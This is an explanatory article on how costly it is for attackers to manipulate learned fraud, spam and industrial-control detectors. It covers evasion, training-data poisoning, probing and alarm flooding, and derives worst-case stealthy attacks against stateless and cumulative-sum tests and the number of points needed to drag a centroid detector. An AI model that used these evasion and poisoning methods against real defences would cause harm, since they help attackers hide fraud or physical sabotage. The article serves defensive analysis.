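# Making it costly for attackers to manipulate AI-based defences

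## What does an attacker pay to manipulate an AI defence?

An AI-based defence is a system that learns from data to recognise attacks, fraud or abuse, and blocks or reports them. Banks use these systems to screen card payments, mail providers to filter spam, and companies to watch their networks for intruders. Learning from examples lets the systems catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but it also makes them open to manipulation. Someone who understands how a system works can shape an attack to get past it, feed it misleading examples, or overwhelm its operators with alarms. Researchers know no general way to prevent this, so much of their work is on how much manipulation costs an attacker and how a defender can raise that cost.

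### How a detector works

Card payments show the mechanism on a small scale. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide losses from card payment fraud in 2024 at $33.41 billion. Reviewing every payment by hand would cost too much, so banks leave most of the screening to software. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's chapter *Credit card fraud detection system*, a typical system has five layers. Two sets of blocking rules run within milliseconds, before the bank authorises the payment. Scoring rules and a model learned from data run soon after and can block the card. Last, human investigators check the payments that seem most suspicious.

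The model scores each payment using its features, which are the payment's measurable properties. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides these into raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country, and aggregated features, which the bank computes from earlier payments on the same card or at the same terminal. A score above the alarm threshold raises an alarm.

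An anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses one of the simplest kinds. This detector computes the average c of all past data points and raises an alarm for a new point x when its distance from c, ‖x − c‖, exceeds a threshold θ.

Suppose a cardholder has made five payments, of $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60, and the detector scores each new payment only by how many dollars it is from the $40 average. With the threshold at 50, a thief's $1,000 laptop scores 960 and raises an alarm. A thief's $85 purchase scores 45 and goes through, so it is a missed attack. The owner's $120 pair of shoes scores 80 and raises a false alarm, which is an alarm set off by harmless activity. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch the $85 purchase, but the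 owner's $75 grocery bill and even a $5 coffee would then set off alarms, since both score 35.

Developers train a classifier on past payments labelled genuine or fraudulent. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as they can. The decision boundary is the line between payments that pass and payments that raise an alarm. An anomaly detector needs no examples of fraud, so it has a chance of catching new kinds of attack.

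Fraud is so rare that a very strict threshold would produce too many false alarms with either sort of detector. In one standard dataset that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of 284,807 card payments are fraudulent. At that rate, 100,000 payments contain 170 frauds. A filter that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the legitimate payments would produce about 998 false alarms, almost six for each fraud. A bank therefore has to let some mildly suspicious payments through, and attackers can exploit this by keeping their payments below the threshold.

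### Five ways to manipulate it

- Staying under the threshold. The attacker keeps each action small enough that the score never sets off an alarm, as the thief does who spends $85 at a time. Such a stealthy attack takes restraint more than skill, and the harm it can do depends on where the defender has put the threshold.
- Disguising the attack, or evasion. The attacker changes the attack until a trained detector classifies it as harmless, while keeping enough of it intact to be useful. A thief might buy resaleable gift cards at a supermarket near the owner's home and leave the foreign electronics shop alone.
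- Poisoning the training data. Many detectors keep learning from the activity they let through, so an attacker can send data that teaches them to accept a later attack. If the detector above adds one $85 payment to its five, the average rises to $47.50, and the largest payment it lets through rises from $90 to $97.50.
- Probing by trial and error. The attacker sends trial inputs, known as queries, and notes which ones the defence accepts. A run of refused and accepted payments gradually reveals where the boundary lies.
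- Flooding the defence with false alarms. The attacker sends large amounts of odd but harmless activity until, as Kloft and Laskov describe it, the operator switches the system off. A gang could also run thousands of strange small payments to keep investigators busy while the real fraud goes through elsewhere.

Attackers combine these methods, and probing is usually preparation for one of the others. To poison a detector like the one above, an attacker has to stay under its threshold the whole time.

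### What the attacker gives up

The attacker's cost is whatever the manipulation takes from the attacker, and much of it does not appear as a sum of money. A thief with a stolen card who wants the $1,000 laptop can stay under the threshold by making twelve purchases of $85 instead, but then has to find goods at that price that somebody will buy. The attack still works but achieves less. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe the same effect for spam in *The security of machine learning*. A message disguised well enough to pass a filter may sell less, which limits how much disguise is worth applying.

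The financial cost to a fraudster comes from losing cards. A fraudster has a limited number of them, and a bank that refuses a payment may also block the card. Lunghi and colleagues stress that this differs greatly from attacks on image recognition, where an attacker can send many trial images before choosing one to use. A fraudster can test the defence only by making real payments, each of which risks the loss of a card.

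Twelve purchases also take longer than one, and the owner may report the card in the meantime. The delay gives banks time to update their filters as spending habits change, so a pattern that took weeks to discover may stop working after the next update. But Lunghi and colleagues add that these updates may come too slowly to stop a fast attacker.

Information may be the hardest thing for a card thief to get. The thief chooses the amount and the merchant, but the fraud score also depends on features aggregated from past payments on the card and at the terminal, which the thief would need to know. Earlier studies of attacks on fraud filters assumed that the attacker had planted malicious software on the victim's device and read the payment history there. Lunghi and colleagues object that this is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, and that it limits how many victims one attacker can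 handle. Even a well-informed attacker cannot freely change some data. Zeng and colleagues list credit-bureau records, a platform's internal risk scores and an account's historical attributes. A filter that relies on these data leaves the attacker less to manipulate.

Exposure is the risk that the manipulation itself reveals the attacker. A burst of trial payments looks unusual whatever the amounts, and Barreno and colleagues make the same point about spammers who test many variants of a message. Human review adds less risk than one might expect because investigators see only the few payments that the software has already marked as suspicious. A fraud that gets past the software therefore need not look convincing to a person.

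An attacker can trade time, money, the number of trials and the risk of exposure against one another. A thief can lower the risk of exposure by spreading the trials over months, or need fewer trials by buying the victim's payment history. A defender who increases one of these burdens therefore has to ask which lighter one the attacker can take on instead.

### Blocking, bounding and deterring

A defender can have three aims. The most obvious is to block the attack, so that the laptop purchase fails. Nobody can guarantee this in general for learned detectors. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that some cryptography has, and that the evidence for most countermeasures is that they seem to work in practice.

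A defender can also accept that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage they do. The $50 threshold doesn't stop the thief, but it keeps each unnoticed payment to at most $90 as long as the average doesn't change. Kloft and Laskov aim at "a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain" and set out a procedure for finding one. The analyst first writes down exactly how the detector learns, what the attacker knows and wants, and what limits the attacker faces, such as the share of the traffic they control. The analyst then works out the best attack within those limits and calculates how far it gets. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds those limits, for example by controlling more of the traffic than the analyst assumed.

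The third aim is to make the attack not worth trying, which requires the attacker's cost to exceed the attacker's gain, meaning the value of a successful attack before costs. Whether it does depends only partly on the detector. A thief who paid $100 for a card and makes one $85 purchase before the owner cancels it has lost money, but a thief who found the card in the street has not, even though the bound on each payment is the same for both. Deterrence also assumes that the attacker weighs costs against gains, which a saboteur with a rich sponsor may not do.

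### The work factor and the first classification

Measuring security by the attacker's expense predates the use of machine learning in security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, took the idea from analysts of physical security and called it the work factor. It compares the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess a second at a terminal needs more than five days to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second needs less than half a second. A work factor therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

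Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle applied "only imperfectly" to computers. They argued that many protection mechanisms cannot be beaten by systematic trial, so an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. Learned detectors have this problem too. But as with passwords, and unlike with many other mechanisms, an attacker can often defeat them gradually, through more queries or more poisoned data, and an analyst can sometimes count how many queries or poisoned examples the attack needs.

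Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed a second principle from physical security, compromise recording, which means reliably recording a break-in instead of preventing it. For example, a thief can still take papers from a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but the damage to the cabinet will show. This is an early version of treating exposure as a penalty for the attacker. But they warned that a clever intruder on a computer can undo the damage and erase the record.

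Three decades later, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), from a group at Berkeley, brought the attacker's effort into the study of learning systems. It derived a lower bound on the number of data points an attacker needs to poison a simple anomaly detector, and sorted attacks along three axes. The first is influence. Causative attacks alter the training data, while exploratory attacks do not. The second is the kind of harm. Integrity attacks get something harmful accepted, while availability attacks cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The third runs from targeted attacks, which must succeed on one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed on any. The spam examples in the group's 2010 paper illustrate the first two axes.

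| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Harmless mail containing the words of a coming spam campaign trains the filter to accept them | Spam padded with ordinary words trains the filter to block normal mail |
| Exploratory | The spammer replaces telltale words with synonyms | Spam carrying the victim's address as sender brings a flood of bounces and angry replies |

For the first cell, they give the example of a filter that looks only at single words. It cannot tell "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", so an attacker can use the second, harmless message to train the filter to accept the first.

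The axes affect the attacker's costs in different ways. Influence determines whether the attacker acts before training or only after it, while the other two determine which errors benefit the attacker. A targeted attacker usually has the harder job. The thief who must buy one specific laptop has fewer ways past the filter than the thief who will take anything resaleable. The classification puts staying under a threshold and disguising an attack in the same cell, although staying under a threshold mainly reduces the attack's effect, while disguising it mainly requires information. NIST's current scheme keeps integrity and availability, adds theft of private information as a third goal, and separately lists what the attacker can control, including training data, inputs and query access.

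### Why analysts assume that the attacker knows the defence

Analysts mostly refuse to count on secrecy, though it looks like an easy way to make attackers work harder for the information they need. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder adopted the same rule for computers under the name "open design", partly because nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

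Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker who doesn't know what sort of boundary a learned detector uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space. One who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. A security estimate that assumes the attacker lacks this knowledge is therefore no longer valid if the algorithm leaks.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's trained model exactly at every moment, even though that model is the closest thing a detector has to a secret key. They make this assumption because an attacker who can listen to the traffic reaching a protected server can collect roughly the same harmless data that the detector learned from, and use it to train a close copy.

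Lunghi and colleagues think that assuming an all-knowing attacker is too strict for card fraud. They concede that a skilled attacker could perhaps obtain any single secret, but argue that doing so for thousands of cards would cost too much. In their model, the fraudster knows the filter's general design and how it builds its features, but not its current trained weights or the card's history. This seems to describe an ordinary card thief better. The stricter assumption is still useful because it gives a minimum cost, which a less informed attacker would at least match. However, a defender who prepares for an all-knowing attacker may accept more false alarms than the real attackers justify.

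The attacker in a test must also use what it knows about the defence. Researchers call an attacker adaptive if it knows the defence and chooses the best attack against it, and a test against anything weaker can mislead badly. Zeng and colleagues ran two attacks on a model that predicts loan defaults, both with full knowledge of the model and the same limit on how far each record could change. The first ignored the rules that make a loan record valid, and an average of 3.7 successful forgeries remained after the researchers discarded the invalid ones. The second followed those rules during the search and changed only the fields an attacker could alter, and 2,832.3 forgeries succeeded on average.

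## How much damage can an attacker do without setting off the alarm?

An alarm threshold that cannot stop an adaptive attacker can still limit the damage, as the $50 threshold did with the card thief. To stay undetected, the attacker has to imitate normal activity, and the closer the imitation, the less harm the attack can usually do. Security researchers call these mimicry attacks. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) uses this argument to build a new measure of how good a detector is.

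They studied industrial control systems, the computers and devices that run waterworks, power grids and factories. Damage to these systems comes in degrees. Someone who tampers with a water plant can make the water slightly too acidic or dangerously so, whereas an intruder who wants to steal a file either gets it or doesn't. A detector can also check the system's readings against the laws of physics. When an inlet valve opens, the level in the tank has to rise. If the reported level stays flat, either a device has failed or somebody is tampering with the system.

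### The residual and two ways to test it

Sensors measure the process, a controller works out commands from the readings, and actuators such as pumps and valves carry out the commands. The detector receives the readings and commands and uses a model of the process to predict each reading. Engineers either derive this model from physical laws or fit it to recordings of normal operation. The residual r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k) is the difference between the reading y(k) and the prediction ŷ(k) at step k. The residual is rarely exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect.

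A stateless test looks at one residual at a time and raises an alarm when |r(k)| exceeds a threshold θ. A deviation smaller than θ has no effect on the test, however often it recurs. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S that starts at zero:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − d)

The cumulative-sum test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold T, and then resets S to zero. The operator sets the allowance d above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back towards zero while nothing is wrong. Suppose θ = 10, d = 2 and T = 40. A long run of residuals of 5 never triggers the stateless test, but it adds 3 to S at every step, so the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm at the fourteenth step.

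The vast majority of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used stateless tests.

### Why detection rates are no use against this attacker

Urbina and colleagues began with ordinary attacks on a room-sized water-treatment plant built for experiments. In one stage of the plant, the controller switches on an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and switches it off below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 is acidic enough to damage the filter membranes and pipes. The researchers used a device placed between the sensors and the controller to report a falsely high pH, which kept the pump running. Both detection tests raised an alarm. When the researchers kept the pump running but reported that it was off, only the cumulative-sum test raised an alarm. That test also caught several random attacks, which gave it a detection rate of 100%.

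None of these attacks tried to avoid detection. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the detector designs a new attack whenever the defender changes the threshold, so the detection rate is 0% at every setting. Researchers usually compare detectors by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, with the same attacks throughout. Against this attacker, the plot is a flat line at zero for good and bad detectors alike, so it can't be used to compare them.

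Urbina and colleagues replaced the detection rate with the greatest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, such as pH points per minute. They plot it against the expected time between false alarms. To estimate that time, they run the system without attacks and divide the length of the run by the number of alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one limits an undetected attacker to a smaller deviation.

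The time between false alarms is used instead of a false-alarm rate because the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector makes a decision. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that decides every second raises about 86 false alarms a day, while one that decides every 15 minutes raises only one in about ten days.

As with the card filter, making false alarms rarer lets the attacker do more damage without being detected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a game between attacker and defender. The same kind of comparison also works for thresholds that a detector learns from data. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) sets fixed and learned thresholds to the same false-alarm rate, then solves the same worst-case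 attack problem against each.

### The best stealthy attack on each test

Suppose a sensor reports the water level in a tank once a minute, and an attacker who controls the sensor wants the largest possible gap between the true level and the reported one. The model predicts each level by adding the net inflow to the last reported level. If a false reading goes undetected, the next prediction starts from it, so errors accumulate.

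Against the stateless test, the attacker's best false reading is always the prediction plus or minus θ. It uses the whole threshold, but the test keeps no record of it, so the attacker can do the same a minute later. After n steps the gap is nθ.

The cumulative-sum test allows one large step. If S is zero, a residual of T + d raises S to exactly T without setting off the alarm. Any residual above d would then push S over the threshold, so the attacker can add at most d at each later step, and the gap after n steps is T + nd. No other sequence of readings produces a larger gap without an alarm. Since max(0, x) is never less than x, each step changes S by at least |r(k)| − d. After n steps, S is therefore at least the total size of the residuals minus nd. Because S must not exceed T, that total cannot exceed T + nd.

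With the values used above, now in millimetres, and supposing that both tests produce false alarms equally rarely, the attacker can reach these gaps:

| Steps | Stateless test (θ = 10) | Cumulative-sum test (T = 40, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 42 mm |
| 5 | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| 100 | 1,000 mm | 240 mm |

The stateless test is stricter for attacks of fewer than five steps. Running both tests prevents the initial jump of 42 mm, but the attacker can still use up the slack T over several steps and reach 240 mm after 100 steps.

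The difference grows when the operator raises the thresholds to get fewer false alarms. Doubling θ raises the stateless figure from 1,000 to 2,000 mm, while doubling T raises the stateful figure only from 240 to 280 mm. Over a long attack, the allowance d matters much more than T. The operator can't set d to zero, because ordinary noise would then push S over any threshold. The allowance has to exceed the model's average error, so a more accurate model permits a smaller d and reduces the damage an attacker can do.

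### Results from water plants and a simulated power grid

In the acidity experiment, the detector's model affected how quickly a stealthy attacker could do damage. Urbina and colleagues ran ten stealthy attacks, averaging four minutes each, against detectors with three models. An attacker would need more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 with the larger of two nonlinear models, but less than three with the smaller one or a linear model. A simpler linear model combined with the cumulative-sum test had caught every attack in the earlier trial, but that perfect detection rate did not predict performance against a stealthy attacker. The extra minutes are useful only if someone or something else, such as a second instrument, can detect the acid in that time.

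In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one, and needs the two to differ by 0.3 m. The experiment consisted of 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, only very low thresholds prevented a spill, and those produced many false alarms. With the cumulative-sum test, a threshold that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any spill.

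Urbina and colleagues consider that number of false alarms tolerable, but it amounts to more than eight a day for a single tank. A plant with a hundred such detectors would have one about every two minutes. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from an eight-hour run, which would contain only about three alarms at that rate.

For a full-scale test, the researchers recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a working US water utility with over 100 controllers. They couldn't attack the plant, so they calculated what ten-minute stealthy attacks would achieve against detectors fitted to the recordings. The cumulative-sum test again did better, and raising its threshold made little difference once the attacker had used up the slack. The researchers also found 4,310 pairs of signals with a highly significant correlation. Predicting a signal with the help of its most closely correlated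 partner restricted the attacker more than modelling the signal alone, if the attacker controlled only one of the two.

The power-grid experiment was a simulation, because the attack would have damaged real equipment. The attacker controlled an actuator and tried to move the grid's frequency away from 60 Hz. The detector received unaltered sensor readings but could not see the altered command. A model that used both commands and readings limited the deviation to about a tenth of what a model that used only past readings allowed.

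The type of controller mattered even more. A proportional controller responds only to the present error, and it let the attacker hold the frequency away from 60 Hz indefinitely. A proportional-integral controller also adds up past errors, so its correction keeps growing for as long as an error remains. The detector's model includes this correction and predicts that the frequency will return to normal. To keep the residual below the threshold, the attacker has to gradually reduce the manipulation to zero.

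The final frequency deviation was therefore zero, but the temporary deviation could be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators. Such controllers can also destabilise a grid when many of them work in parallel, so often only the central control system uses one. They give no lasting protection against false sensor readings, because false readings make them correct towards the wrong value. On the other hand, the simulated attacker knew in advance how much electricity consumers would use. A real attacker would have to guess this, and so would either leave a safety margin or risk setting off the alarm.

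### When small errors add up

In the tank, every undetected error stays in the system. In other processes earlier errors fade or grow, and this can matter more than the choice of test. ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate the cases mathematically. In a simplified version with one variable, let λ be the factor by which the process multiplies an existing error at each step, and let the attacker add an error p each time. After n steps the total is

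p(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹)

If λ is below 1, the total levels off at p/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, an attacker who adds 10 mm per step never gets beyond 100 mm, and one who adds 2 mm never gets beyond 20 mm. If λ is exactly 1, as in the tank, the total keeps growing by p at every step. If λ is above 1, it grows faster and faster. With λ = 1.05 and 10 mm per step, it exceeds 26 metres after 100 steps. The false readings needed to hide such growth also increase rapidly, according to ud din and colleagues, until they no longer look normal and reveal the attack.

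In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) derived upper limits on the error an attacker can cause without raising an alarm, for processes in which errors fade. Their detectors square the residual and scale it by the normal noise. The stateless version, known as the chi-squared test, raises an alarm when the result exceeds α. The cumulative version adds up the results, subtracting an allowance b at each step, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold T. In the long run, the limit is proportional to √α for the stateless version and √b for the cumulative one. T does not affect the long-run limit, because the error from the single large step it allows fades.

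The ratio between the two limits is √(α/b). With two sensors, b has to be slightly above 2, while α is 4.6 for a false-alarm rate of 10% and 9.2 for a rate of 1%. The stateless limit is therefore about 1.5 times as large as the cumulative one at 10%, and 2.1 times as large at 1%. (Murguia and Ruths write that it is at least twice as large, which is true of α/b but not of its square root at the 10% end.)

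An attacker can take the single large step safely only if they know the current value of S, which the detector never sends over the network. Murguia and Ruths count this as a security advantage of the cumulative test. The advantage is modest because an attacker who doesn't know S can still use exactly the allowance at every step, which leaves S unchanged, and give up only the initial large step.

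### Where the limit fails

An attacker who controls every sensor and every actuator can escape the limit. The attacker uses the actuators to drive the process into a dangerous state and reports the readings that the model predicts, so the residual stays normal. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* that such an attack is provably undetectable if the attacker also knows the system exactly.

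The attacker then has to gain access to enough devices, and analysts can count how many. In a motor, speed and torque depend on each other, so an attacker who falsifies the speed also has to falsify the torque. Anand and colleagues report that, in a standard test model of a power network with five generators, an attacker has to corrupt at least two further actuators to manipulate the easiest generator without any trace in the residual, and six for the hardest.

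In some physical systems, the damage has no limit even when the attacker controls less. The effects of certain patterns of commands cancel out at the sensors but keep growing inside the process, and in an unstable process the error in the operator's estimate can grow without bound. Urbina and colleagues also include highly nonlinear and chaotic systems in this group. Designers of defences sometimes have to leave such systems out. For example, *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) redesigns controllers to withstand stealthy attacks but considers only systems in which the estimation error stays bounded.

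Badly placed sensors can also let an attacker do damage without setting off the alarm. In one example from Anand and colleagues, the operator of seven connected tanks measures the level only in tank 1, although the level in tank 6 is the one that matters. An attack on the water supply causes a large deviation in tank 6 while keeping the signal from tank 1 below the alarm threshold.

When errors accumulate, an attacker with enough time can exploit any detector whose allowance is above zero. Urbina and colleagues measure damage per unit of time, and they concede that none of their models can keep the pH above 5 forever. A slow attack can also poison a detector that keeps learning.

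The calculations also assume that the attacker must avoid every alarm, but a busy operator who is used to false alarms may ignore a few more. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarm from "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms exactly as often as in normal operation. Hidden attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the defender adds other detection methods, because an alarm records only that a reading exceeded the threshold, not by how much.

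### Stealth against every possible test

The limits so far apply to particular tests, and a defender might switch to a better one. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) therefore defines stealth without reference to any detector. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how much evidence the readings provide, on average, that they come from the attacked system rather than the normal one. An attack is ε-stealthy if D divided by the number of readings stays at or below ε in the long run. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) justifies using the divergence. The test with the best possible trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks compares how likely the readings are with and without an attack, and the divergence limits how well even that test can do.

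Suppose a patient attacker shifts every residual by s, and the residuals are independent with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Each reading then adds s²/(2σ²) to the divergence. For a shift of 0.1σ, that is 0.005 per reading. After 100 readings the total is 0.5, which is too little for any test to detect the attack reliably. After 10,000 readings it is 50, and a test that uses all of them would almost certainly detect the attack.

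To keep the total at 0.5 over 10,000 readings, the attacker has to reduce the shift to 0.01σ. If errors accumulate, the damage is then 100σ, compared with 10σ for the 100-reading attack, so the attacker does ten times the damage but takes a hundred times as long. A long memory therefore makes slow attacks much less productive, although it doesn't stop them. It also requires a model whose systematic errors are smaller than a hundredth of the noise, which few real plants are likely to have.

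More recent work calculates the best attacks under such limits. *Path Integral Methods* covers attacks on nonlinear systems. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) covers attacks on linear systems that the defender can only partly observe, including attacks that adapt as they go.

### Neural-network detectors

Many newer detectors use neural networks to learn what normal readings look like. One common type compresses a set of readings, reconstructs it, and uses the reconstruction error as the residual. According to *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), such networks can become so flexible that they also reconstruct slightly manipulated readings well, which makes them less sensitive to attacks that stay within normal ranges.

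*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests several ways of hiding an attack from these detectors. The easiest form of mimicry is a replay attack, in which the attacker sends readings recorded on an earlier day. It requires no calculation and no knowledge of the detector. In a simulated water network with 43 sensors, the detector normally flagged 60% of the time steps under attack, and replaying old readings for all the sensors reduced this to zero. But when the attacker controlled fewer than 40 sensors, replay made detection more likely than no disguise at all, because the old readings no longer matched the genuine ones from the remaining sensors.

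More sophisticated mimicry needs far less access. On data from a real water-distribution testbed with 82 sensors, an attacker who knew the detector reduced the detection rate from 68% to 12% by altering four sensors. An attacker who did not know the detector but had access to all the sensors reduced it to 24% after training their own network on about 16 hours of normal data. In a live trial on the testbed, the detector caught four of five manipulations when the researchers did not hide them, and none when they disguised the readings.

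*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes how other researchers hid real attacks on a water-treatment plant from a neural detector by altering the readings of an average of 2.87 out of 12 sensors. The paper's own attack changes only when readings arrive, not their values, so protecting the values alone would not prevent it.

These experiments measured detection rates, not how much harm the hidden attacks could do. Ud din and colleagues also measured the physical effect. Their attacker needed recordings of normal driving and the ability to alter messages on a vehicle's internal network, but no knowledge of the vehicle's model or its detector. In a simulation, the attack moved an electric vehicle 2.51 m sideways and kept it outside its lane for 3.37 seconds. A chi-squared detector raised alarms on 0.7% of the readings during the attack, slightly fewer than in normal driving. In a second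 test, which connected real control hardware to a simulated truck, the truck's speed deviated by 7.7 km/h. Attackers may therefore not need, in practice, the full knowledge that Urbina and colleagues assumed for their worst case.

The same study tested five neural detectors, all set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two of them monitored only the sensor under attack and flagged 0.1% of the attack samples. The other three compared several sensors and flagged between 22.7% and 27.9%, because the vehicle's real movement showed up in the readings that the attacker had not altered. Ud din and colleagues stress that even the two detectors trained on examples of this attack missed about three quarters of the samples. For an operator, however, a jump in the alarm rate from 1% to about 25% is a strong signal, so the attack was hardly stealthy against the three detectors that compared sensors. An automatic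 response would still have to act within a few seconds.

Comparing sensors helps only if the detector keeps enough of the information. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) examines a detector for a hydraulic system that condenses its residual to eight numbers. The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But for 64.7% of the combinations of a task and one to four compromised channels, the attacker could find small changes that affected the task and left the residual practically unchanged. An attacker who can rescale and offset four channels can make eight adjustments, which is often enough for their effects on a short residual to cancel out. These blind spots disappeared with the full residual of 85 numbers.

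Physical laws can further limit the damage an attacker can do undetected. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) adds a conservation law to a model of how people move through a city, and defines the "attack margin" as the resulting percentage cut in the worst undetected damage. Each compromised device gives the attacker one more independent way to falsify the data, but the law can remove only a fixed number of these. The paper estimates the worst damage with a numerical search that may miss the worst attack, so the true figure may be higher. The experiments on neural detectors have the same limitation because they measure only the damage done by particular attacks, whereas the formulas for the stateless and cumulative-sum tests give the most damage any stealthy attack can do under their assumptions.

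## How much does it cost to corrupt a detector that keeps learning?

The limits on stealthy attacks in water tanks and power grids assume that the detector stays the same during an attack, but many detectors change. Normal activity on a computer network varies with the time of day, the programs people run and the customers who use it. Hoffman (2021) notes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that data describing this activity quickly goes out of date. Operators therefore retrain their detectors weekly or daily, and some detectors update themselves after every data point.

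Nobody checks most of this new training data by hand. Anyone who can send traffic to a protected server can add to the data, even if they can't alter or delete what is already there. An attacker can therefore poison the detector gradually, with each accepted point a little closer to the planned attack than the last.

### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov calculate how much effort this takes against their centroid detector, which raises an alarm for any point farther than a radius r from the centre c, the average of past data. The attacker wants to get a particular attack, a point A outside that radius, past the detector, and so has to move the centre towards A until A is within r of it. D is the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If A starts three radii from the centre, the attacker needs D = 2.

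Suppose the detector starts with n genuine points and never forgets any. A new point x moves the average by (x − c) divided by the new number of points. The detector learns only from points it accepts, so x can be at most r from c. The attacker's best choice is therefore a point right on the boundary, in the direction of A. The first such point moves the centre by 1/(n+1) radii, the next by 1/(n+2), and so on. After i attack points,

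D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n+k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n+k−1 and n+k. Solving for i gives the attacker's minimum cost:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 6,389 points for D = 2 and 53,598 for D = 4. The number grows this fast because each new point has less effect as old data accumulates. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give a new proof of it.

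A detector that never discards old points also follows real changes more and more slowly, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Kloft and Laskov therefore study detectors that keep a fixed number of points, n. The simplest version stores only the centre and moves it 1/n of the way towards each new point. Every attack point shifts the centre by the same 1/n radii, so D = i/n. With n = 1,000, moving the centre two radii now takes 2,000 attack points, and moving it four radii takes 4,000.

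Choosing more carefully which old point to drop does not help the defender much. Dropping a random one gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov's update formula implies that dropping the oldest is worse for the defender, although they treat it as essentially equivalent. For the first 1,000 steps, the detector discards genuine points from the original region, while each new point sits at the edge of a region that has already moved. The centre therefore moves more than 1/n of a radius each time, and the attacker can shift it two radii with about 1,160 points.

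In simulations with 100 stored points, the attacker still made linear progress when the detector dropped the old point most similar to each new one, even though this rule keeps the stored data varied. With many features, the attacker progressed even faster than against the simplest version.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. A working server also receives harmless traffic, which pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new points. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. A harmless point moves it back by D/n on average, because harmless points are centred on the original position. The expected change per new point is therefore

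[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

This is positive at first and falls to zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), so the expected displacement can never exceed that value, however long the attack lasts. For an attacker with a 5% share, the limit is 0.053 radii. With n = 1,000, the centre moves 94% of that distance within 3,000 new points, and continuing the attack after that gains almost nothing. To reach an attack two radii beyond the boundary, the attacker would need two thirds of the data.

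The ceiling applies to the centre's average position, and the actual position fluctuates around that average. For n = 1,000 and a 5% share, Kloft and Laskov's variance formula allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, so a patient attacker could sometimes find the centre well past 0.053 radii. These fluctuations shrink as n grows.

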